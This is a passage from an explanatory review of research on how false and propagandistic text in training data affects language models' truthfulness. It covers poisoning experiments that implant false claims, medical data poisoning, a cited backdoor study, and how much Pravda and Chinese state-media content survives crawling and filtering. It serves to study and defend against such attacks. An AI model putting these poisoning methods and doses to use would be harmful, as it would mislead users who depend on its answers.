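Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the relationship was causal. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every document relevant to a sample of the questions (about 30% of the training text), and retrained it from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had mostly gotten those wrong too. This is some of the most direct evidence that losing sources makes a model less accurate on the facts those sources contained.

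They extrapolated that a model would need something like a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of a sample of Wikipedia facts, which suggests that this forecast was far too pessimistic.

The study counted support for right answers but not for competing false ones. Few people write that Dante was born in Naples, but a popular myth may appear more often than the correct answer. If frequency were all that mattered, we would expect the model to repeat the myth. A simple count of pages also doesn't distinguish pages that assert a myth from pages that quote it to refute it.

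### False statements that appear together

A model predicts each word from the text before it, and the reliability of that text can also inform the prediction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that false statements tend to appear near other false statements. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

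They looked for this pattern in a collection of articles in which annotators had labeled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the events were labeled certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. This supports the idea only weakly, because such labels normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place could count as a false event.

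The argument for why a model would learn to track truth is stronger. Ravfogel and colleagues set up an artificial world in which each example contains two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with a nationality. With probability ρ both facts are right. Otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first fact whether the example is reliable can predict the second more accurately. When there are many possible answers, the average saving in bits, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model, is

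$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are true. Even 0.08 bits was enough for a small model to learn the difference between true and false examples. Trained on 99% true examples, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. After about 7,500 batches, its internal activations began to separate true examples from false ones. Around the same time, it started giving the correct second answer a lower probability when the first fact was wrong.

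Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, behaves similarly. Ravfogel and colleagues asked it to complete sentences about which language someone speaks. The right answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true statements from false ones, the right answer tended to become more probable, even after false sentences.

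However, this internal signal is fragile. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained classifiers to read it from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. With simple statements, the classifiers ranked a true one above a false one at least 96% of the time. They did worse when the team added typos, changed the word order or translated the statements into French or Spanish. The separation between true and false statements also weakened on questions that the model answered correctly, so a model may know a fact without having a robust internal marker of its truth.

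Popular myths are a bigger problem because, in the artificial world, the "true" answer is the one that usually follows a given subject. If most pages on a subject repeat the same myth, a model that learned this way could treat the myth as true and a page that corrects it as unreliable.

### Sources as personas

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer a related explanation that relies more on style in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Reliable sources share features such as a formal tone and agreement on many facts, so a model might learn to treat the BBC and the New York Times as variants of one truthful "persona." If a question reads as if it came from such a source, the model would answer as that source would, even on a subject where the myth is more common overall.

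One test used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A classifier used Alpaca's activations while Alpaca read a TruthfulQA question to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful. The classifier scored about 65% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, which was better than guessing but far from reliable. Alpaca had not yet started its answer, so the classifier must have picked up something about the question.

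Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, though the test questions had no facts in common with the training questions. Training on false answers cut the share to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain.

Joshi and colleagues take this as evidence that the training switched the model to a truthful persona. The style clues in TruthfulQA suggest that the model may instead have learned to answer "no," a possibility they mention themselves. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers did carry over to that set, where truthfulness fell to 31%.

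Joshi and colleagues ran a cleaner test using invented arithmetic, in which each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. They trained small models on equations from four made-up authors. In one version, two authors were right at least 80% of the time on every operator, and the other two at most 20%. In the other version, each author was reliable on a different set of operators. The models' activations predicted truthful answers better when the same authors were reliable on every operator. So a model can learn that some sources are generally trustworthy, but only if its training text contains such sources.

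If that holds for real training text, losing reputable publishers could do more harm than their share of that text suggests, because they help the model learn what a reliable source looks like. A propaganda site that copies a newspaper's style would also make it harder for the model to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. No study has directly tested either effect yet.

### When truth and error are equally common

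Frequency, clustering and style vary together on the real web. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed these differences to test whether next-word prediction favors the truth by itself. The training text was 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each appeared exactly twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. Krestnikov trained models of four sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, from scratch on this text.

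In some runs the errors were random, and in others they all followed one false rule for each type of problem.

Krestnikov then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share} = \frac{r}{r + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here *r* is the probability of the correct solution, and each *w* is the probability of one possible wrong solution. Each problem had 12 possible wrong solutions on average, but the training text contained only one of them. A model that only matched the frequencies in that text would split its probability evenly between the correct solution and the wrong ones, giving a share of 50%. A share above 50% shows a preference for the correct solution that frequency can't explain.

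The 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution a share of 59.0% against random errors, and 59.4% on a separately generated set of problems. Against a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The models therefore slightly favored correct solutions over random errors, but not over errors that followed a consistent rule.

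Smaller models fell below 50% even against random errors. They had learned less and assigned some probability to wrong solutions that never appeared in the text, so the result doesn't show that they preferred falsehoods. The smallest model did this even after training on a similar set of problems with no errors, where it scored 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

### Why the usual measure exaggerates

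Most researchers compare the right answer with a single wrong one and count how often the right one gets the higher probability. This makes a model look more truthful than it is. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong answers and the model has no information about which of them appeared in the text. It assigns 50% to the right answer and 5% to each wrong one. The right answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong one, but no more likely than all the wrong ones combined.

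Krestnikov applied three measures to the same 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors:

| Measure | Result | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Share against all possible wrong solutions | 59.0% | 9.0 points |
| Share against the one wrong solution in the text | 77.6% | 27.6 points |
| How often the right solution beats the one in the text | 87.4% | 37.4 points |

The two comparisons with a single wrong solution overstate the preference three- to fourfold. This overstatement disappears with a consistent false rule, because each problem then has only one wrong solution. In an experiment with small models, adding a second false rule raised the rate at which the right solution won from 47% to 79%, while its share stayed at about 48%.

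### What decides which errors survive

The paper's title refers to Krestnikov's original explanation, which was compression. A model that has learned arithmetic can produce every right answer from a few rules, but it has to memorize random errors one by one. Correct answers would then prevail because they take less space to store. If so, false rules should do worse when the model has to store more numbers to use them. Krestnikov tested false rules with tables of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers, but the share of the correct solution did not rise with table size. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the work rather than a demonstrated cause.

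How predictable the errors are seems to matter more. In a larger experiment, on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution had a share of 54.5–56.8% when the wrong solutions were random. The share fell to 43–45% when a single visible digit in the problem determined which wrong solution appeared, a pattern the model could learn. The drop may just reflect lower confidence in the correct solution rather than a switch to the false system. In the models with 474 million parameters, for example, the correct solution was still more likely than the wrong solution selected by the digit, with 65% of their combined probability.

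Consistency doesn't always protect an error. In one exception, a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem left the correct solution with 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

The balance between true and false text also matters, especially when the errors follow a consistent rule. With four random errors for every correct solution, the models preferred the correct one 36.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. When the errors followed a consistent rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the text was false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% was false.

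These models are tiny by current standards, and mathematics is unusual because its right answers follow from rules. A model can't work out from rules that cracking knuckles is harmless. Krestnikov also ran one experiment on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo." The models again showed no preference for the true version. But they had no later training, quality filters or reputable sources to learn from, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

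### Why popular falsehoods are the hard case

A popular myth is much more like Krestnikov's consistent rule than a random error. People who believe that cracking your knuckles is harmful nearly all give the same reason, so a model can learn the claim as easily as it learns a fact. If the myth also appears more often than its corrections in the training text, a model trained only to predict the next word should favor it. This fits Lin and colleagues' 2021 finding that the models that best matched their training text also repeated popular falsehoods most often.

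The later improvement must then have other causes. Better filtering may have raised the share of pages that correct the myths, larger models may be better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and developers train chatbots to give the corrected answer. Published results don't show how much each contributes. All three depend on someone having written a good correction, which may be why models did so well on a famous list of psychology myths and so badly on autism. The two studies used different models and methods, so this comparison is only suggestive.

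The amount of false text in a degraded information environment may therefore matter less than how consistent it is. If a thousand pages repeat the same wrong date, it could displace the right one, whereas a thousand different wrong dates would do little harm because none would gain much probability. The Pravda network's recycled articles repeat the same false claims in this way, and pages written by a single AI model could do so too if it makes the same mistake each time.

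TruthfulQA would miss most of this damage. Each of its questions needs a published source for the right answer, so it covers falsehoods that somebody has already corrected. A new claim with no corrections would be a harder test, and researchers can introduce such a claim by adding false documents to a model's training data. Koopman and Zuccon suggest a similar experiment for old myths, in which researchers continue training an open model such as OLMo 2 on text that supports or refutes the myths, then check which ones it accepts.

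## What false documents do when added to training

Researchers can test how false text affects a model by training it on documents that make a false claim and then asking it about the subject. The results depend heavily on how much false text the model sees (the dose) and on which model they compare it with.

Further training on one narrow subject makes a model forget other things even when all the text is true, so comparing a model with itself before the training can greatly overstate the harm done by false documents. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on false statements about national capitals. Its accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic and professional knowledge, fell by 4.39 percentage points. But a copy trained on true statements about the same capitals fell almost as far, and the difference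 of 0.31 points could easily be due to chance. In a second pair of models, trained on statements about the spleen, the model given false statements lost 8.0 points, only 0.2 more than the one given true statements.

The copy trained on true statements is a matched control, a comparison system that researchers train the same way but on true text instead of false. Without it, they would have blamed the false statements for damage that came mostly from the retraining.

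### How much false text it takes

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of false text in the training data. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on passages about 52 well-known facts. Some passages gave the right answer and others gave a plausible wrong one, for example that narcolepsy is the inability to sleep. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news stories, forum posts, academic papers and social media.

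When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50%, they gave it 27–33% of the time. The figure passed 55% only when at least 90% of the passages were false, and it peaked at about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract attaches the 55% figure to the whole range from 50% up, but its results section doesn't support that.)

The Qwen models still favored the truth when true and false passages were equally common. Krestnikov's small models showed no such preference when the errors followed a consistent rule, but they were trained from scratch. The Qwen models had already learned most of these facts in their original pretraining, and the false passages had to override that learning.

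False answers mostly replaced correct ones. The share of unclear answers stayed at roughly 25–35%, so users would have had no extra hedging to warn them. When the passages were entirely false, the change came abruptly after about 1,000 training steps, or at most a million tokens.

The experiment's training passages were all about the 52 facts. After long training on false passages, the models' explanations broke down into loops and fragments, which suggests general damage as well as a changed fact. Some of the passages meant to be false are arguably true. Several passages teaching that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck describe street hockey, which people often play with a ball.

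In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how many false documents a model must be trained on before it accepts a false claim. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and trained it on one false claim at a time, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. Another language model wrote up to 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the claim was true. In the standard setup, the team mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 false documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens.

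Medical researchers have reported harm from a far smaller share of false text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues trained models from scratch on The Pile, a public collection of text, after replacing a little of it with false medical articles. The supplement describes a clean baseline and six versions with 1.3 billion parameters in which 0.5% or 1% of the training text was false. Even 0.5% came to about 157 million tokens, roughly five times the combined length of the 50,000 false articles, so the training text must have included the same articles repeatedly.

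The team then tried replacing much smaller shares of the training data. When it replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives that amount as one million of 100 billion tokens, or about 2,000 articles. TechSpot reported that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% level, but that is the total rate, and a model trained on clean data also gets some answers wrong.

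A million tokens is also about the amount at which Slocum and colleagues' model began to accept false claims. False documents made up half the training text in their standard recipe, but one part in 100,000 in the medical study. The number of false documents may therefore matter as much as their share. However, the outcomes were very different, since the medical study found a small rise in harmful medical text, while Slocum and colleagues' model came to accept a specific claim.

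### What standard tests miss

Alber and colleagues found the harm by reading hundreds of passages that the models wrote after short prompts, such as the name of a treatment followed by "risks". Standard medical tests didn't reveal it, since the corrupted models did as well as the clean ones on benchmarks that included MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Models this small probably score only a little above chance on such questions, so they had little accuracy to lose. That explanation doesn't apply to OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which scored about the same on three medical tests in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* whether its extra training used false samples or clean ones.

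Broad tests can easily miss a narrow change because they include few questions about any one fact, but false documents can also do wider damage. TechSpot reported that, at doses of 0.5% and 1%, the medical models also produced more harmful text on subjects the false articles didn't cover. Churina and colleagues found that scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell steeply after training on false passages but only modestly after training on true ones. Yet six of eight comparisons across TruthfulQA and a test of alignment showed no significant change, so a model can evidently learn dozens of new falsehoods and keep its TruthfulQA score.

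### From an answer to a decision

A model that gives a false answer when asked directly may not use it in a later task. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game. They trained eight open models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 statements per country naming the wrong capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin." They trained matched controls on the same sentences with the right capital.

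The game uses a board of eight city cards: the true capital, the false one and six others. The model can't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions about whether the country's capital is one of four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. The correct answers for any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. The training text never mentions the game.

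The table gives the results for five of the eight models, averaged over five runs.

| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False card picked, after true training | False card picked, after false training | Right card picked, after true training | Right card picked, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
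| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Across all eight, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. In the game, training on false documents made them pick the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the matched controls did.

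Part of this gap comes from the design. The direct test compares only two candidates and counts any preference for the false one, however slight. In the game, the false card beats the true one only if the model wrongly answers at least two, and usually three, of the four questions that separate them. But the gap exists even before the rule is applied. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favored the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models trained on true statements.

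The direct test can also miss harm. In runs with 500 statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed a correct pick to the false capital. By comparison, two copies trained on true statements differed in this way on only about three boards. The direct test missed the harm because it records only which answer the model prefers, and false training had almost erased the preference for the true capital without reversing it.

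Many of the extra errors had no obvious link to the falsehood. After training on false documents, Gemma-2-9B picked the right card 26.4 percentage points less often, but the false card only 10.3 points more often. This may be because when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match can be a third city.

Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one model by training it on the true capitals. Afterward it preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but it picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than choosing at random. Controls given the same extra training picked it 88.4% of the time. The model had apparently lost the ability to answer this kind of question rather than still acting on the false capitals, since it rarely picked them and answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. Accuracy after the repair was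 much higher, at 82.7%, when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. That version is closer to the web, where the truth usually stays online next to the error.

### A story that outlasts its number

During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, but only 24 of them faced charges for allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

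Tian and Rizoiu trained separate copies of a Qwen3.5 model on these posts, on corrected versions and on neutral text. The 100 passages made up 1.76% of a small training run of 256,000 tokens. They then gave each model 12 requests, such as to summarize the fires or write a public briefing, 10 of which didn't mention arson. They ran the whole experiment three times. Models trained on the false posts stated that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text.

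Seven of those 15 answers gave the original figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so an auditor who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out which part of the posts was responsible, the team wrote passages that paired each number with each description of the offense. When passages gave the correct figure of 24 but used the phrase "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers still falsely claimed there had been arrests. When passages gave 183 but described the charges correctly, no answers made that claim, although 41.7% repeated the number. Each combination had only 12 answers, but the wording had the same effect in all three repeats.

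With further training, models also repeated the false figure of 183 less often, but decisions based on their answers got slightly worse. Asked how many people had faced charges for deliberately lighting fires, models trained on the false posts gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early on and in 3 of 48 by the end. The team checked each reply against cutoffs of 50 and 100, both well above the true figure, and found that wrong results rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The false posts don't explain all of these errors. Models trained on neutral text were wrong 68 times out of 96, mostly because they made up large numbers, and no model ended up giving the correct figure.

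### How firmly models hold the claims

A model trained on a false claim might repeat it only when a question resembles the training text. Slocum and colleagues tested whether models also repeat such claims in answer to other questions. They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news, such as a golfer rejecting a contract, to obvious nonsense, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

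The model applied most of the claims to tasks that didn't mention them. After training on the cake documents, for example, it used the false baking temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The team also challenged the claims by telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and by having another model argue against it for four turns. The model usually kept affirming the claims, except for the most absurd ones.

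Giving a model more time to reason hardly helped. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted false claims at least as readily as smaller ones, and GPT-4.1 accepted them more strongly than the smaller models in its family.

Models gave up false claims much more easily when the claims came from a prompt rather than from training. A model told to accept a claim would use it in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar difference. It compared 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim, with a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied. The second approach worked better than ordinary prompting,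 but the model abandoned the claims when challenged over several turns.

Even after training, models did not consistently treat the absurd claims as true. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text. Classifiers could also use the internal activations of a smaller Llama model to separate most of the implanted falsehoods from true statements, but they failed on the most plausible ones, which mainly concerned recent events.

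Slocum and colleagues found that replacing respected institutions with invented ones, or removing every sign of authority, made hardly any difference to whether a model accepted a claim. It mattered much more that the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim clearly. These results offer little support for the suggestion, from Joshi and colleagues' work on truthful "personas", that a model might learn to discount unreliable sources. But they don't test it directly, because nearly all the documents on a subject supported the same false claim, so the model had no chance to learn which sources to prefer.

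### Warning labels and fact-checks

A clear warning that a document is false does not reliably stop a model from learning its claims. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both notices made training less effective at implanting absurd claims but made little or no difference for plausible ones. The model easily identified the documents as false when asked about them directly, so it had learned the warning as well as the claims.

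One method did work in every case. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which an instruction stated that the facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the model went back to the correct answers. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model played a role but not its ordinary answers.

*Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* describes an audit of four frontier models, which gave 2,268 replies about 63 fabrications from eight known influence operations. The models correctly rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checking organization had debunked, but only 76% of the rest. This seems to conflict with the idea that training on text that calls a claim false still teaches the claim, because published fact-checks should then do harm or, at best, nothing.

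The most likely explanation is the placement of the denial. In the labeled documents, one notice comes before several hundred words that assert the claim as fact, and training rewards the model for predicting those words despite the notice. A fact-check denies the claim within the text itself and usually explains what really happened, so the model is trained to predict the correction. The corrected bushfire posts worked the same way, and models trained on them asserted arson arrests about as rarely as models that had seen only neutral text.

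If this is right, a warning banner above a false article does little good once the article is in the training data, even if it helps human readers. Rewriting the article would work much better.

The fact-check result is weaker evidence than the experiments because the fact-checks were not assigned at random. Fact-checkers tend to pick claims that have already attracted attention, and those claims probably attract other critical coverage too. In the audit, the models echoed the wording of corrections published in time for training, which hints that training data is involved, but that analysis was exploratory. The effect may also have more to do with hedging than with belief. The models repeated disinformation in only 3% of cases and gave unclear replies in another 16%, so most of the improvement must have come from turning vague replies into firm rejections.

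### How these doses compare with the web

In most of these experiments, falsehoods were far more concentrated than they are on the open web. The documents used to train the Qwen2.5 models were all about the test facts, and almost nothing in the Llama model's extra training contradicted the claim about cakes. The false text also came at the end of training, so no better sources followed that could have corrected it.

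The medical study is the closest to real pollution, because the false articles were scattered through a full pretraining run that also included genuine medical research. But its models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the team tested them without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot and can repair some of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu mixed instruction training with the false statements, and the model still scored 1.6 to 2.0 points lower on MMLU than one that had instruction training alone. They did not test a version with true statements instead, so the falsehoods may not have caused the drop.

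Whether these doses are realistic depends on whether the share of false documents in the training data matters more than their number. If the share matters more, 0.001% of the 5.9 trillion tokens used for Olmo 3 would be 59 million tokens, or nearly 100,000 articles of the length used in the medical study. The Pravda network publishes that many within weeks, although filtering and deduplication would presumably remove a large part of them. If the number matters more, a few thousand articles might be enough for a single claim. No experiment has settled this for models near the size of frontier systems.

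The articles would also need some variety to have their full effect. When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied documents with paraphrases of a single text, the model still answered direct questions falsely but applied the false claim much less in related tasks. A network that recycles the same stories might therefore change a chatbot's answers about those stories without much effect on related tasks.

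Plausibility probably matters more than any of this. The higher the probability a model assigned to a false claim before training, the more readily it accepted the claim afterward. That initial probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Claims about events after the end of the model's original training data were especially easy to implant, because nothing in that data contradicted them. The model already leaned toward some of these claims before the experiment, so not all of that success came from the false documents. An invented story about a recent event has the same advantage on the real web, at least until someone publishes a correction.

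## How much propaganda reaches real training data

In the experiments on false documents, researchers decided how much of the text was false. A real propaganda article can change a model's weights only if a crawler finds and saves the page, software separates the article from the page's menus and code, and the text gets through the developer's filters. Many pages drop out at these stages, so a crawled page may never become training text.

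### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network has used AI tools to publish millions of articles online. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group at the Atlantic Council that investigates influence operations, looked for them in the Common Crawl web archive. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive contained 37 of the network's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later.

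DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to shape chatbots' answers. Dougan's remark about changing "worldwide AI" is better evidence of that intent than the English site's sitemap. The sitemap makes the site easy to crawl, but most sites that want search traffic also make crawling easy.

Forty thousand pages is about 0.002% of a single monthly crawl of roughly 2 billion pages. DFRLab's audit doesn't establish its conclusion that this much propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. DFRLab tested what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had learned, and that model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

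DFRLab also cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers. The experiment doesn't show that 250 articles can change a model's answers about a war.

Some propaganda pages are crawled without their article text. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, runs websites that distribute state media under other names. Their articles load only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript. Common Crawl's bot doesn't run it, and DFRLab found no article text in the several archived pages it checked. Paid press releases on the same sites load normally, and Llama could reproduce one almost word for word. In that release, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN announced its documentary about the Iraq War.

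### How much survives filtering

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to other people's web pages would end up in training data. They studied public comments and ran the test on saved copies of pages, so they posted nothing on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three shares:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

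Of the crawled pages sampled, 3.4% have comments. On those pages, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived when software extracted the text, and the filters used for Olmo 3 then kept 5.5% of what remained. An inserted comment would therefore reach the training data from about 0.13% of all the pages sampled, mostly because so few pages have comments. A comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data.

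Rule-based checks for things like length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. A check for English kept 40.4% of those, and the quality score kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters didn't single out the inserted text.

These rates allow a rough guess about the Pravda network. Its English pages would pass the language check. If they passed the other two checks as often as the comment pages did, about 5,400 of the 40,000 would remain, and removing duplicates would reduce that number further. Slocum and colleagues' model typically began to accept a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but those documents all supported the same claim, while the Pravda articles cover many different stories.

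Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of pages is more than Wikipedia's share of Olmo 3's data, which is 0.067%. But a campaign would have to post on every page with comments in the crawl to reach that level. The estimate also comes from a single open set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a separate test, about two-thirds of the false claims inserted into text kept their meaning after such a rewrite.

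Later training may remove more. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens came from text favoring one company over a rival. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favored company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary chat training, the gap was 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept a larger share of its bias, 7.4 of 18.6 points. The study tested opinions about cars, planes and vaccine makers, so false factual claims might last longer or fade faster.

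### What developers disclose

The Allen Institute publishes its filters, which include a list of blocked web addresses. A developer can use such a list to exclude propaganda sites it knows about. According to DFRLab, Meta also removes duplicates, filters pages and scores them for quality before training. DFRLab expects smaller developers to filter less strictly.

The largest companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check how well they do this. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’...*, asked Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to comment on research into state influence over their models. Meta declined, and the others did not respond.

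A list of blocked sites also misses propaganda that has spread to sites not on the list. In the one large dataset that researchers have examined closely, most of the propaganda was on unlisted sites.

### Chinese state media in an open training set

That research, *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), consists of six studies that trace a path from government control of the media to the answers of commercial chatbots.

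For the first study, the team collected two sets of Chinese articles, which it calls state-coordinated media. One had 530,694 newspaper articles that, according to earlier research, closely followed scripts from the central government. The other had 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political philosophy. The team compared both sets with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a cleaned and deduplicated open training set built from Common Crawl.

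Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences. The measure was cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

Here *a<sub>k</sub>* and *b<sub>k</sub>* are the number of times sequence *k* appears in each document. The cutoff was 0.2. Two documents with 500 sequences each, none repeated within a document, would reach it if they had 100 in common. Two research assistants checked pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

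About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the search term. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate. Propaganda can therefore be a small share of the whole dataset but a much larger share of the text on subjects a government cares about.

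Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Most matching documents shared only passages with the state articles, and many combined several pieces of content. The team concludes that official wording spreads across the Chinese internet, often without anyone reprinting a whole article. A match therefore shows that official wording reached a document, and the matching passage may well be true.

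The study's best-known comparison is misleading. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the research team's article in Good Authority, describes state-produced news as 41 times more common in the training set than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares all documents containing official wording with only the documents hosted on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for state media, they matched 0.13% of documents, which makes state media about 12 times as common.

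Easy access probably helps state media reach training data. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, points out that state outlets are often free to read, while prominent Western outlets have paywalls. Censorship also keeps out criticism that Chinese writers might otherwise have published, and a search for matching text can't measure what is missing.

### What models can recite

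If a model can complete a distinctive passage from memory, the passage was probably in its training data. Checking for this is one of the few tests outsiders can run when the training data is secret.

In January 2023, the Russian state broadcaster RT published an article promoting a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived the article at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave the article's opening to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, the model reproduced the rest nearly word for word. DFRLab used the base version because chat training makes memorized text harder to extract.

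The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, though Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that crawled text doesn't always reach the model. The model could also have been trained on the pages without memorizing them. Earlier research cited by Waight and colleagues found that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could reproduce only about 1% of its training data. Models memorize more when they are larger and when a text is repeated. A failed completion is therefore weak evidence that a text was left out of training, even though a successful one is good evidence that it was included.

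In their second study, Waight and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on commercial models. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if turning the continuation into the real ending required changing fewer than 40% of the characters.

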